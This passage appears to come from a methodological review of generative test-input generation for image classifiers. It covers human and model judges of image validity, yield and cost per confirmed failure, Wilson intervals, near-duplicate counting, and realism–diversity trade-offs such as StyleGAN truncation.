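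That percentage is the judge's precision, and it depends on what share of the images reaching the judge are bad. VLTest had already filtered out alterations that seemed likely to change the answer. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good images and 10% of bad ones. Byun and colleagues found MNIST failures by random sampling, and people accepted 663 in 1,000 of them. If the judge screened those failures, about 95% of the images it accepted would be good. People accepted only 310 in 1,000 of the failures from their uncertainty search, and there the figure would be 81%. A judge's published precision therefore may not carry over to a different search. Precision also doesn't measure how many real failures the judge rejected.

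Other measurements of these models vary widely. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), people and five models scored how well generated pictures matched descriptions of several objects and their relations. The average scores of two groups of people correlated at 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), while the models' scores correlated with people's at 0.43 to 0.56. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because a group average is steadier than any one person's scores. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

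More recent models do much better. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models questions about real and generated images without showing them the generation prompts. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 91% of the questions about what an image showed, compared with 81% for the best of five human experts. Across all the questions, which also covered image quality, authenticity and safety, it led the best expert by about eight points. But most of the 23 models scored around 60%, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

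Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that batch size and image order substantially changed a model's accuracy, so it is safest to fix both before the judging starts.

A strong judge can now do much of the sorting, but people should still label a random sample of both the images it accepts and those it rejects, to estimate how often it wrongly accepts or rejects an image. The rejected images are easy to forget, but some may be genuine failures of the classifier. For example, if the classifier and the judge both mistake a 9 for a 4, the judge will reject the image because its label appears to have changed.

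### Who rates what, and in what order

People can check a few hundred failures in full. In Kang and colleagues' study, people took about seven seconds to rate an image, so three people rating 100 images each would need about 35 minutes in total.

The raters should not know the requested class, the classifier's answer or where an image came from. The evaluator can mix the failures with real test images and with generated images that the classifier got right, and show them to each rater in a different random order. Hiding the origin doesn't help if raters can recognize it from the images themselves. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compared two image generators, tested for this by showing a rater 48 images, half from each generator, and asking which generator had made each one. A rater who can't tell should get about 24 right.

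For each image, the rater should answer "What does this show?" and choose from all the classes or "none of these". The two raters in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) instead judged whether each image was a valid example of a named class. This is quicker, but a rater who has just read "nine" may see a 9 in a doubtful scrawl. When there are too many classes to list, Riccio and Tonella's four options are a reasonable substitute if their order varies, so that raters can't work out which class the evaluator wanted.

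*DILLEMA* (2025) edits photographs with a diffusion model. Crowd workers checked 300 of its edited ImageNet pictures, drawn at random from everything the method had produced, and found that all but one had kept their label. But bad pictures can be far more common among those the classifier gets wrong, as they were with Byun and colleagues' digits, so raters need to check those pictures specifically.

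Each batch should include a few attention checks, which are images that anyone paying attention would label correctly. Riccio and Tonella put one in every survey and accepted only workers who passed it. They also required that other clients had approved at least 95% of a worker's earlier tasks. These precautions catch careless workers, but careful workers can still misread an image. The real test images in the batch help estimate how often this happens. If people give the official label to only 80% of real house numbers, an evaluator should not expect a higher rate for generated ones.

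The rule for ambiguous images has to be set before anyone sees the ratings. With three raters, a simple rule is to accept any answer that at least two give and to call the image ambiguous if all three differ. A stricter rule would require all three to agree, which makes sense when a single false failure would be a serious problem. Ambiguous images should stay in the total but not count as confirmed failures. Leaving them out of the total makes a generator that produces many of them look better than it is, as happened with SINVAD on ImageNet.

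Using only two raters is riskier because one may be stricter than the other. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, two raters disagreed on 46 images in one comparison, and the same rater had rejected 44 of them. A short training session with shared examples can reduce such differences. Ghobari and colleagues trained their two raters for about three hours but still had to drop about 13% of the images. A third person can also settle disagreements. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), that person did not see the earlier answers, and the researchers finalized all the labels before revealing which system had produced each output.

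Raters should judge realism in a separate question, after they have chosen a class. For digits, the question might be "Could this be a scan of something a person wrote?" Their answers for real images are again the baseline, because people will call some real images fake. Crowd workers can judge handwriting, but they may not know what a plausible satellite image or X-ray looks like. On the power-line photographs, the two trained raters could spot distorted scenery, but only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the diffusion model had added snow.

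The answers to the two questions then determine how the evaluator records each misclassified image:

| What most raters say it shows | Could it occur in use? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The requested class | Yes | Corner case, and a confirmed failure |
| The requested class | No | Confirmed failure, but unrealistic |
| Another class | Either | Label changed |
| None of the classes | Either | Invalid |
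| No majority | Either | Ambiguous |

An image whose label changed during generation can still reveal a real mistake if the classifier's answer also differs from the class people now see. The evaluator can keep such images in a separate list under their new labels.

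## Measuring yield and cost

Once people have judged the images, the evaluator can count the confirmed failures. If there are fewer than expected, it helps to split the yield into four stages:

yield per seed = (usable seeds ÷ all seeds) × (misclassified ÷ usable) × (valid ÷ misclassified) × (label kept ÷ valid)

The intermediate counts cancel, leaving confirmed failures divided by seeds, but the separate fractions show where the losses occur. Maryam and colleagues published the count at every stage for each of their generators. They started from 100 seeds each time and ran the evolutionary search twice from the same seeds, once with a small starting step and once with a step ten times as large. Each of the last two columns lists the number of images that the classifier got wrong, the number of those that people found valid, and the number of valid images that also kept their label.

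| Dataset | Generator | Usable seeds, of 100 | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 4 → 2 → 2 | 99 → 73 → 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 8 → 6 → 5 | 96 → 67 → 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 44 → 20 → 6 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | Autoencoder | 66 | 33 → 17 → 7 | 66 → 26 → 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 36 → 11 → 5 | 83 → 30 → 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 66 → 26 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
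| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 32 → 17 → 5 | 39 → 12 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 46 → 21 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 78 → 47 → 29 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | Autoencoder | 14 | 14 → 11 → 9 | 14 → 14 → 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 → 63 → 23 | 85 → 71 → 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 86 → 79 → 39 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 25 → 23 → 21 | 25 → 20 → 15 |
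| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 87 → 77 → 36 | 99 → 86 → 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 71 → 70 → 65 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

With small steps, the MNIST autoencoder's yield is 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.50 × 1.00, or about 2%. Nearly all the loss occurs at the second stage, because small steps rarely changed the classifier's prediction. With large steps, the yield is 0.99 × 1.00 × 0.74 × 0.49, or 36%, and the losses come at the human checks. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model's yield with large steps is almost the same, at 0.87 × 1.00 × 0.62 × 0.69, or 37%. It loses more seeds at the start, but fewer of its images lose their labels at the end.

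Counting only the classifier's wrong answers would rank the generators differently. On house numbers with large steps, the diffusion model produced the most misclassified images (95, against the GAN's 83) but the fewest confirmed failures (4, against the GAN's 15). No generator produced more than 15 confirmed failures on house numbers at either step size. Over all thirty runs, people confirmed 634 of the 1,819 failures reported by the search, or 35%.

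Images the two raters disagreed on count toward the total but not as valid, so these validity figures are stricter than those of Riccio and Tonella.

The paper's text sometimes contradicts its table. According to the text, the diffusion model produced up to "32×" more label-preserving images than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, which differ by 32 and have a ratio of about 7. The claim that GANs kept up to seven times as many labels as other generators on the simpler datasets seems to contain the same mistake, since the largest such ratio in the table is under 4. According to another passage, nearly half of the valid pizza images lost their label. That is true for the GAN, but the diffusion model kept 63 of 73 pizza labels with large steps and lost nearly half of its labels on teddy bears.

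Newer tools may have higher yields. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that HyNeA, a diffusion-based generator, was better at finding failures than the framework of Maryam and colleagues, and that people rated HyNeA's images as more realistic.

### What larger steps did

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across their generators that larger steps make worse pictures, and the overall count supports them. With larger steps, the share of misclassified images that people found valid fell in eight of the fifteen comparisons and rose in seven. The share of valid images that kept their label also fell in eight and rose in seven.

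Results varied widely between generators, though. Validity fell from 53% to 31% for the CIFAR-10 autoencoder and from 46% to 32% for the CIFAR-10 GAN, but rose from 74% to 84% for the teddy bear GAN. The clearest harm was to the diffusion model on house numbers, where the number of misclassified images confirmed as failures fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that it was the worst of fifteen comparisons.

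Part of the comparison is biased against large steps. When small steps change the classifier's answer for only a few seeds, those seeds were probably already close to a wrong answer and needed less alteration than the rest. The MNIST autoencoder's four small-step images are an extreme case. The two settings can be compared more directly on the ImageNet photographs, where small steps also succeeded for most seeds. There, step size hardly affects the number of confirmed failures. The pizza diffusion model produced 65 confirmed failures with small steps and 63 with large ones. But small steps took an average of 84 rounds per seed, and large steps took 13. At about two seconds per image, that is roughly 82 hours of rendering compared with 12.

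It therefore makes sense to start with large steps, show people the first few dozen misclassified images, and reduce the step size if too many images no longer match their original labels.

### The cost of a confirmed failure

The published figures are enough to estimate what each run cost. The search rendered 25 candidates in each round, so

images rendered ≈ usable seeds × average rounds × 25

The MNIST autoencoder with small steps renders 99 × 245.41 × 25, or about 607,000, images, which takes 164 seconds at 0.27 milliseconds each. The classifier got four of the final images wrong. Two people judged each of these, and the eight judgements confirmed two failures. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model with large steps renders 87 × 14.18 × 25, or about 31,000, images, which takes 16.3 hours at 1.9 seconds each. Its 87 final images need 174 judgements, which confirm 37 failures.

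All the costs in the next table are estimates of this kind. They leave out the time to train the generator and run the classifier, and they assume the program renders images one at a time. They also use an upper estimate of the number of images, because ten of the 25 candidates in each round carry over from the previous round and a program could reuse their images.

| Run | Images rendered | Rendering time | Human judgements | Confirmed failures | Rendering per confirmed failure | Judgements per confirmed failure |
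|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST autoencoder, small steps | 607,000 | 2.7 min | 8 | 2 | 82 s | 4.0 |
| MNIST autoencoder, large steps | 156,000 | 42 s | 198 | 36 | 1.2 s | 5.5 |
| MNIST diffusion, large steps | 58,000 | 15.5 h | 174 | 12 | 78 min | 14.5 |
| SVHN GAN, large steps | 82,000 | 2.4 min | 166 | 15 | 10 s | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN, large steps | 44,000 | 1.3 min | 138 | 5 | 15 s | 27.6 |
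| CIFAR-10 diffusion, large steps | 31,000 | 16.3 h | 174 | 37 | 26 min | 4.7 |
| Pizza autoencoder, large steps | 1,600 | 19 s | 50 | 15 | 1.3 s | 3.3 |
| Pizza diffusion, large steps | 23,000 | 12.4 h | 146 | 63 | 12 min | 2.3 |

The yield in the first row depends on what is counted. It is 2% per seed and about three in a million per rendered image, but 50% per image shown to a person, compared with 36% for the run with large steps. To collect 36 confirmed failures with small steps, an evaluator would need about 1,800 seeds and 11 million rendered images. Rendering them would take only 49 minutes, and the evaluator would save about 54 judgements if the 50% held up, but that figure comes from four images, which are far too few to tell whether it would.

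The yield per seed can mislead in the same way. The pizza autoencoder confirmed only 15 failures from 100 seeds, against 44 for the GAN, because the classifier could not recognise 75 of its blurry reconstructions to begin with. But encoding another few hundred test images costs almost nothing. Per image shown to a person, the autoencoder did better than the GAN, at 60% against 44%. (Its search needed fewer than three rounds per seed on average, so many of these pictures were probably already so blurred that the classifier barely recognised them. They may be confirmed failures and still not look like photographs.)

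Changing the denominator can also change which setting is better. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* used StyleGAN2 generators and ran each search until it had 25 misclassified images. On MNIST without truncation, this took 504 seeds, and people accepted 11 of the 25 images, which is 44% of the images shown but 2.2% of the seeds. With a fixed, moderate truncation, the search took 455 seeds and people accepted 20 images (80% of images shown, 4.4% of seeds). With truncation that the program adjusted for each seed, it took 161 seeds and people accepted 15 images (60% of images shown, 9.3% of seeds). The fixed setting is therefore better per image shown, and the adjusted one is better per seed. The paper prefers the adjusted setting because it treats seeds per accepted image as a measure of human effort. However, people looked at 25 images in both cases, so the fixed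 setting gave them more accepted failures for the same work.

The classifier discards most candidates automatically, and a fast decoder can render half a million useless images in minutes. Human judgement is then the scarce resource, so the figure to compare is the yield per image shown to people, and the yield per rendered image can be ignored.

With a diffusion model, rendering time is no longer negligible. On CIFAR-10, the GAN would need about 740 seeds, ten minutes of rendering and 1,020 judgements to reach the diffusion model's 37 confirmed failures. At the seven seconds per rating that Kang and colleagues measured, those judgements would take two hours, compared with 20 minutes for the diffusion model's images. The diffusion model therefore saves about an hour and 40 minutes of rating but takes 16 hours to render its images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial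 images, budgeted £9 an hour for its participants. At that wage the saving is worth about £15, so the diffusion model is cheaper only if an hour on the graphics card costs less than about 90 pence.

That calculation assumes crowd workers and pictures anybody can recognise. If a specialist needs a minute per image, as might happen with X-rays or damaged power lines, the GAN would take an extra 14 hours of the specialist's time. Rendering can also run overnight or on several machines at once. For most serious uses, people's time is therefore scarcer than rendering time, and an evaluator should choose the generator with the higher yield per image shown.

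If an automatic judge sorts most of the images and people check only a sample, rendering may account for a larger share of the cost. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) had vision-language models relabel generated images close to the classifier's decision boundary and compared their answers with those of people recruited online. All but one of the models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, and the paper chose a fairly small one, Qwen3-VL-8B, for its balance of accuracy and cost. The paper's search took one to four seconds per test on average, while Mimicry, an earlier search through StyleGAN's latent vectors, took 12 to 97. Those times cover only generating the images, and a fast search with a low yield can still be expensive per confirmed failure.

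### Uncertainty in small counts

A yield based on a handful of failures is very uncertain, and the usual error bar can hide this. The textbook formula for a proportion p from n attempts is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 2 confirmed failures from 100 seeds, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, although a yield cannot be negative. For no failures, it gives 0% to 0%, but 100 attempts cannot show that failures never happen.

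Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the CLT of the title, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With 100 results, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

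[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

The extra terms pull the interval towards the middle of the scale when n is small and make almost no difference when it is large. Some results from Maryam and colleagues look like this with Wilson intervals:

| Result | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST autoencoder, small steps, per seed | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7% |
| The same run, per image shown | 2 of 4 | 15–85% |
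| MNIST autoencoder, large steps, per seed | 36 of 100 | 27–46% |
| MNIST GAN, large steps, per seed | 42 of 100 | 33–52% |
| CIFAR-10 GAN, large steps, per seed | 5 of 100 | 2–11% |
| CIFAR-10 diffusion, large steps, per seed | 37 of 100 | 28–47% |

The GAN's lead over the autoencoder on MNIST could easily be chance. The diffusion model's lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain, because the observed ratio of 37 to 5 is compatible with a true ratio from about 3 to 18.

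When yields are low, the width of the interval should be judged relative to the yield, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for rare events in general. A margin of two percentage points is excellent for a yield of 37% but useless for a yield of 2%. Measuring a 36% yield to within half its value takes about 27 seeds, while measuring a 2% yield that precisely takes about 750. A pilot of 30 seeds is therefore enough to recognise a productive search but not to compare two poor ones.

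All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent. If an evaluator takes ten images from each of 20 seeds and one image fails, the others from its seed probably fail too. With a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same seed, the 200 images contain as much information as about 36 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem, exams with several questions about the same passage of text. The standard correction for grouped data still gave poor intervals in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every sample size. The simplest solution is to count each seed once, as a success or a failure.

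### Near-duplicates

Maryam and colleagues' search stops at the first wrong answer, so each seed contributes at most one failure. If the search continued, it could change a latent number from 0.540 to 0.541, render practically the same 9, and record a second failure. Counting thousands of such copies would let an evaluator raise the yield without learning anything more about the classifier, and people would have to judge the same picture repeatedly.

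Software testers have met this problem with fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of the utility cxxfilt, nearly all of which a popular tool had classed as unique. The researchers ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to see which fix stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped nearly all the crashes. Some bugs caused more than 10,000 of the crashes, and one caused only two.

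No such test exists for a classifier, because retraining changes its answers to many inputs at once and there is no single faulty line to correct. Researchers therefore estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) represented each misclassified image by its true and predicted classes and the features a standard image network extracts from it, then grouped the images into dense clusters. For one MNIST classifier, 9,270 misclassified images formed 85 clusters, and for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 3,575 formed 177.

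Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use the same clusters to compare methods for choosing which images to label. They argue that comparing failure rates is highly misleading, because a test set with many failures may reveal only a few faults, and that redundant failures waste a limited labelling budget. This seems right, but the number of clusters depends on the clustering program's settings, which the 2021 paper chose using numerical scores and an inspection of feature patterns. Nobody can show that the images in a cluster fail for one reason, so the number of clusters is not a count of faults in the way that nine corrections are.

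Automatic grouping can also split one error across many groups or put different errors in the same group. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* tried a second method, which compares the last few function calls before each crash. This method sorted the inputs from the nine errors into 595 groups. About 16% of the groups mixed inputs from different errors, so keeping one input from each group could have lost some errors.

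For generated images, a cautious rule is to count at most one failure per seed and then merge near-duplicates with a latent-distance check like that of Byun and colleagues. Keeping the merged images lets the evaluator redo the count if the distance turns out too large. Different seeds can still lead to similar images, so even this count is an upper limit on the number of distinct mistakes. If 14 of 18 confirmed failures are 9s with an open loop, reporting one frequent kind of mistake and four other images is more informative than reporting 18 failures.

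The share of seeds (starting images) that lead to any failure is also useful, because failures from a few seeds cover a much narrower range of inputs than the same number from many. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured this share for tests that alter existing images with fog, blur or changes of brightness. It counts every altered image that the classifier gets wrong as a corner case, whether or not the image looks realistic. The tests compared rules for choosing which image to alter next. Only 7% of seeds led to a failure with the published rule TensorFuzz, compared with 65% with DeepHunter, another published rule. The paper's own rule, which spreads the effort more evenly, raised the share to 78%.

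### What a yield report must state

Guo, Tao and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on a related family of methods, which choose tests by how much of a network's internal behaviour they exercise. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, found that the papers evaluated their methods in such varied ways that the field needs standard benchmarks. Even the choice of what to measure inside the network can change the cost greatly. Vekariya and colleagues obtained similar results from runs that averaged about two hours with the fastest measure and more than two days with the slowest. A reader can compare two yields only if each report gives:

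- the number of seeds, and how many remained after each of the four stages, including the seeds that the classifier got wrong at the start;
- the unit of every percentage (seed, rendered image or image shown to a person), with a 95% interval;
- the generator, the step size and the rule for stopping, such as a limit on rounds or a quota of failures;
- the number of images rendered, the time this took and the hardware;
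- the number of human judgements, the number of raters per image, and what happened to disputed images;
- the number of seeds with at least one confirmed failure, the rule for merging near-duplicates, and the counts before and after merging;
- the number of confirmed failures that people also found realistic.

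## How realism, yield and diversity trade off

All the searches described above limit how unusual an image can be, for example by clamping latent numbers or penalising long latent vectors. If an evaluator loosens one of these limits, the search can still reach every image it could reach before, along with some new ones. The number of misclassified images within reach and the highest loss the search can find may therefore rise, but they cannot fall. This is the basic reason to expect a trade-off between realism and failures.

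Suppose a decoder has a single latent number, which ordinary sampling draws from the standard normal distribution, and a classifier fails whenever that number is above 3. Ordinary sampling gives about 1.35 failures in 1,000 draws. Centring the sampling on 3 instead of 0 raises this to about 500, but these are all images that ordinary sampling rarely produces. They are also more extreme on average, with a mean latent number of about 3.8, compared with 3.3 for the failures found by ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling goes above 3.8 only once in about 14,000 draws. Weighting failures by how likely they are can correct an estimated error rate, but it doesn't make the images more typical.

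### What the human check changes

Those 500 images are misclassified, but they are not yet confirmed failures. Suppose people can recognise the image only while the latent number is below 4. The counts then look like this:

| Centre of the sampling | Misclassified, per 1,000 draws | Confirmed, per 1,000 draws | Confirmed, % of misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 98 |
| 2 | 159 | 136 | 86 |
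| 3 | 500 | 341 | 68 |
| 4 | 841 | 341 | 41 |
| 5 | 977 | 136 | 14 |
| 6 | 999 | 21 | 2 |

As the sampling moves outwards, the number of misclassified images keeps rising, but the number of confirmed failures peaks between 3 and 4 and then falls sharply because people reject nearly all the images. An evaluator who moves the centre from 5 back to 4 gets more realistic images and more than twice as many confirmed failures. Moving it from 2 back to 0 also makes the images more realistic, but almost all the failures disappear. A tighter limit can therefore raise or lower the confirmed yield, depending on where the search started.

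This is consistent with the argument about limits. Loosening a limit keeps every confirmed failure reachable, but it may add so many bad images that the average attempt is less likely to find a failure.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, found a similar peak when they trained a classifier on generated images. They guided a diffusion model towards images that made a classifier uncertain, and stronger guidance made the trained classifier more accurate, but only up to a point. The same happened when they generated larger pools of ordinary images, up to 2.4 million, and kept the 130,000 that the classifier was most uncertain about. They think the strictest selection picked up harmful outliers.

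### Truncation on three datasets

Giorgi Merabishvili, Oliver Weißl and Andrea Stocco tested one realism control directly in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. They used StyleGAN2, which first converts its random latent vector into a second vector, w, that controls the picture layer by layer, from overall shape to fine texture. Truncation pulls w towards its average w̄:

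w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation changes nothing when ψ is 1, but when ψ is 0.6, it moves a latent number of 1.2 whose average is 0.2 to 0.8. It multiplies the distance between any two vectors by ψ, because the average cancels out when one vector is subtracted from the other. Truncation therefore always reduces diversity in latent space. It would also remove almost all the failures in the one-number example above, because at ψ = 0.6 only numbers that started above 5 would end up above 3, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

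Real searches don't need such extreme values. Mimicry, a tool from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), looks for images near the boundary between two classes. Merabishvili and colleagues built on it and compared two searches.

**Style mixing** starts with a truncated image, such as a 9, and finds the classes that the classifier scores as the most likely alternatives. If one of them is 4, the program blends part of the 9's vector w with that of a 4, using binary search to find the smallest share of the 4 that changes the classifier's answer. The blended image must also stay similar to the truncated one on two automatic measures.

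**First-flip search** keeps the original random vector fixed, lowers ψ in steps, and stops at the first value that changes the classifier's prediction. It doesn't mix in another class.

The style-mixing experiments used six fixed values of ψ and an adaptive rule. The program normally rejects a seed if the classifier labels its untruncated image wrongly or with too little confidence. Under the adaptive rule, it instead lowers ψ for such a seed until the image passes or ψ reaches 0.5.

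Each setting ran until it had produced 25 boundary pairs, each with one image the classifier got right and a related one it got wrong. Two raters then judged whether the misclassified image was a valid example of the intended class. They knew the class but not the setting, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A "yes" therefore means that the image is valid and has kept its label, but it may not be realistic.

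Each cell of the table gives how many of the 25 images the raters accepted, the yield per seed, and a diversity score. The diversity score is the average perceptual distance between accepted images, measured by a neural network.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11; 2.2%; 0.194 | 23; 5.3%; 0.240 | 13; 4.7%; 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12; 2.3%; 0.224 | 24; 4.8%; 0.236 | 13; 5.2%; 0.404 |
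| ψ = 0.8 | 16; 3.5%; 0.215 | 25; 3.5%; 0.173 | 16; 6.3%; 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14; 2.6%; 0.190 | 25; 3.5%; 0.203 | 15; 6.0%; 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20; 4.4%; 0.152 | 24; 6.1%; 0.166 | 17; 10.8%; 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17; 3.8%; 0.143 | 25; 4.8%; 0.170 | 16; 13.6%; 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15; 9.3%; 0.252 | 22; 13.0%; 0.214 | 13; 5.1%; 0.421 |
| First-flip search | 19; 3.8%; 0.156 | 25; 26.9%; 0.227 | 16; 6.0%; 0.386 |

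These yields are the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds, and the paper's table lists them under "Fault Rate". The paper's text instead defines fault detection as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. That share would be close to 100% for every setting, because the search only records images that have changed the classifier's answer. A few seed counts in the text also differ from the table, and the figures above follow the table.

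### Where the extra yield came from

On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1.0 to 0.6 doubled the yield per seed. Most of the gain came from the human check, where the number of accepted images rose from 11 to 20, while the number of seeds needed fell by only a tenth. Validity and confirmed yield therefore improved together, at the expense of diversity, which fell by 22%. (Latent distances shrink by 40% at this setting, so the accepted pictures lost less variety than the formula alone would suggest.)

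The increase from 11 to 20 is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring settings could be. The diversity scores are also noisy. The score at ψ = 0.9 is higher than the score without truncation, which was computed from only 11 images.

The gain on CIFAR-10 came from an earlier stage. Between ψ = 1.0 and 0.5, acceptance rose only from 13 to 16, but the number of seeds needed fell from 275 to 118, so the yield per seed nearly tripled. A tighter limit restricts which images are reachable, but it can still increase the share of seeds that lead to an error. Truncated images may have passed the program's confidence and similarity checks more often. Truncation may also bring images closer to a class boundary. If w̄ is an average over all ten classes, lowering ψ pulls a picture of a cat towards a blend of all ten.

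This kind of pull could also explain why first-flip search works, since the search changes the classifier's answer just by making an image more average. On Fashion-MNIST, it found 25 errors from only 93 seeds, and the raters accepted all 25. In one MNIST example, people rejected the untruncated image, although the classifier gave the intended answer. At ψ = 0.55, the image was a valid digit, but the classifier got it wrong.

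On MNIST, the adaptive rule had the highest yield per seed and the highest diversity of any setting. Of its 15 accepted images, 12 came from seeds that the ordinary procedure would have discarded. Because it truncates only where necessary, it doesn't pull every image towards the average by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, though, it needed 255 seeds, and its acceptance, yield and diversity were almost the same as without truncation, possibly because most seeds passed the confidence check at the start and the rule rarely truncated them. A fixed ψ of 0.5 gave more than twice the adaptive rule's yield on CIFAR-10.

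Whether to give up diversity depends on the cost of having people reject bad images. Without truncation, collecting 20 accepted MNIST failures would mean showing people about 45 images instead of 25. Crowd workers could rate the extra images at little cost, which is worth it for more varied failures, but moderate truncation becomes more attractive if the rating needs a specialist.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in image generation in general. Its method produces more varied images, and one optional step makes them match their planned attributes better. With one generator, that step lowered the share of valid images from 95% to 90%, according to an AI judge. If reliable screening takes far fewer resources than generation, a user can replace the invalid images and keep the variety.

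### Similar controls in other generators

For diffusion models, the closest equivalent to truncation is the guidance scale. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that stronger guidance from a classifier raised precision (roughly, the share of generated images that look like real ones) but lowered recall (the share of real variety that the generator covers). *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) found a similar trade-off without a separate classifier. But *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (2023), which tried guidance scales from 1 to 10, found that extreme values could reduce both precision and diversity.

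Sampling temperature has much the same effect in autoregressive models, which build an image or a text piece by piece. The model gives each possible next piece a score s and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible pieces, with scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88% of the time when T is 1 and 98% of the time when T is 0.5. In a decoder that starts from normally distributed latent numbers, multiplying them all by a factor below 1 has the same effect as truncating them towards zero.

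Other controls limit the size of a latent vector or its distance from the seed. Yüksel and colleagues capped the length of the change to an image's latent vector at ε. Duan and colleagues divided the line from the seed to the latent vector of an image from another class into ten steps. They stopped at the fifth step because images generated beyond it looked more and more like the other image, and the tenth step would have reproduced an image of the other class.

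Very few of these controls have had the kind of test that truncation has had:

| Control | To make images more typical | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Lower ψ | Human acceptance, yield per seed and diversity |
| Guidance towards the class | Raise the scale | Quality and diversity of ordinary images |
| Limit on latent change | Lower ε | Accuracy of classifiers trained on the images |
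| Distance from the seed | Take fewer steps | Changed predictions and automatic similarity |
| Guidance towards an error | Lower the strength | Changed predictions and automatic quality scores |

Merabishvili and colleagues suggest calibrating guidance and temperature in the same way as truncation, but leave this to future work. Maryam and colleagues found that search step size had no consistent effect on validity, so each generator needs its own trial of step size.

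The amount of realism lost for each extra failure can also change sharply along the scale. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes SAGE, a system that generates dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. SAGE trains two models, one mainly for realistic driving and one mainly for causing collisions. It then averages their parameters in any proportion the user chooses, so the user can try many settings without further training. The table shows the results at three values of the weight on danger.

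| Weight on danger | Success against a replayed drive | Unrealistic-behaviour penalty | Success against a trained driving program | Unrealistic-behaviour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.33 | 11% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.48 | 14% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.43 | 28% | 1.47 |

Against a car that replays a recorded drive, the middle setting tripled the successes and reduced realism only slightly, while the last step reduced it far more. Against a trained driving program, the middle setting added almost no successes. A setting that works well for one system may therefore work poorly for another.

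SAGE also treats some conditions as absolute. Its training always ranks a path through a building below any path that respects the map, however dangerous the resulting situation, because such a path is impossible. Someone evaluating images can also treat validity and label preservation as absolute, and trade off only realism, yield and diversity.

### When automatic scores improve and labels change

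Automatic scores take little effort to compute, and they work best for choosing a setting when the main danger is poor image quality. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* tested nine learning rates for HyNeA, which adjusts a small network attached to a diffusion model until the classifier fails. The lowest rates took up to 20 minutes per image, while higher rates took less than about 200 seconds but made the pictures look worse. Across these settings, the automatic score FID agreed closely with human ratings of realism, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Reducing the learning rate below a millionth added time but hardly improved the pictures.

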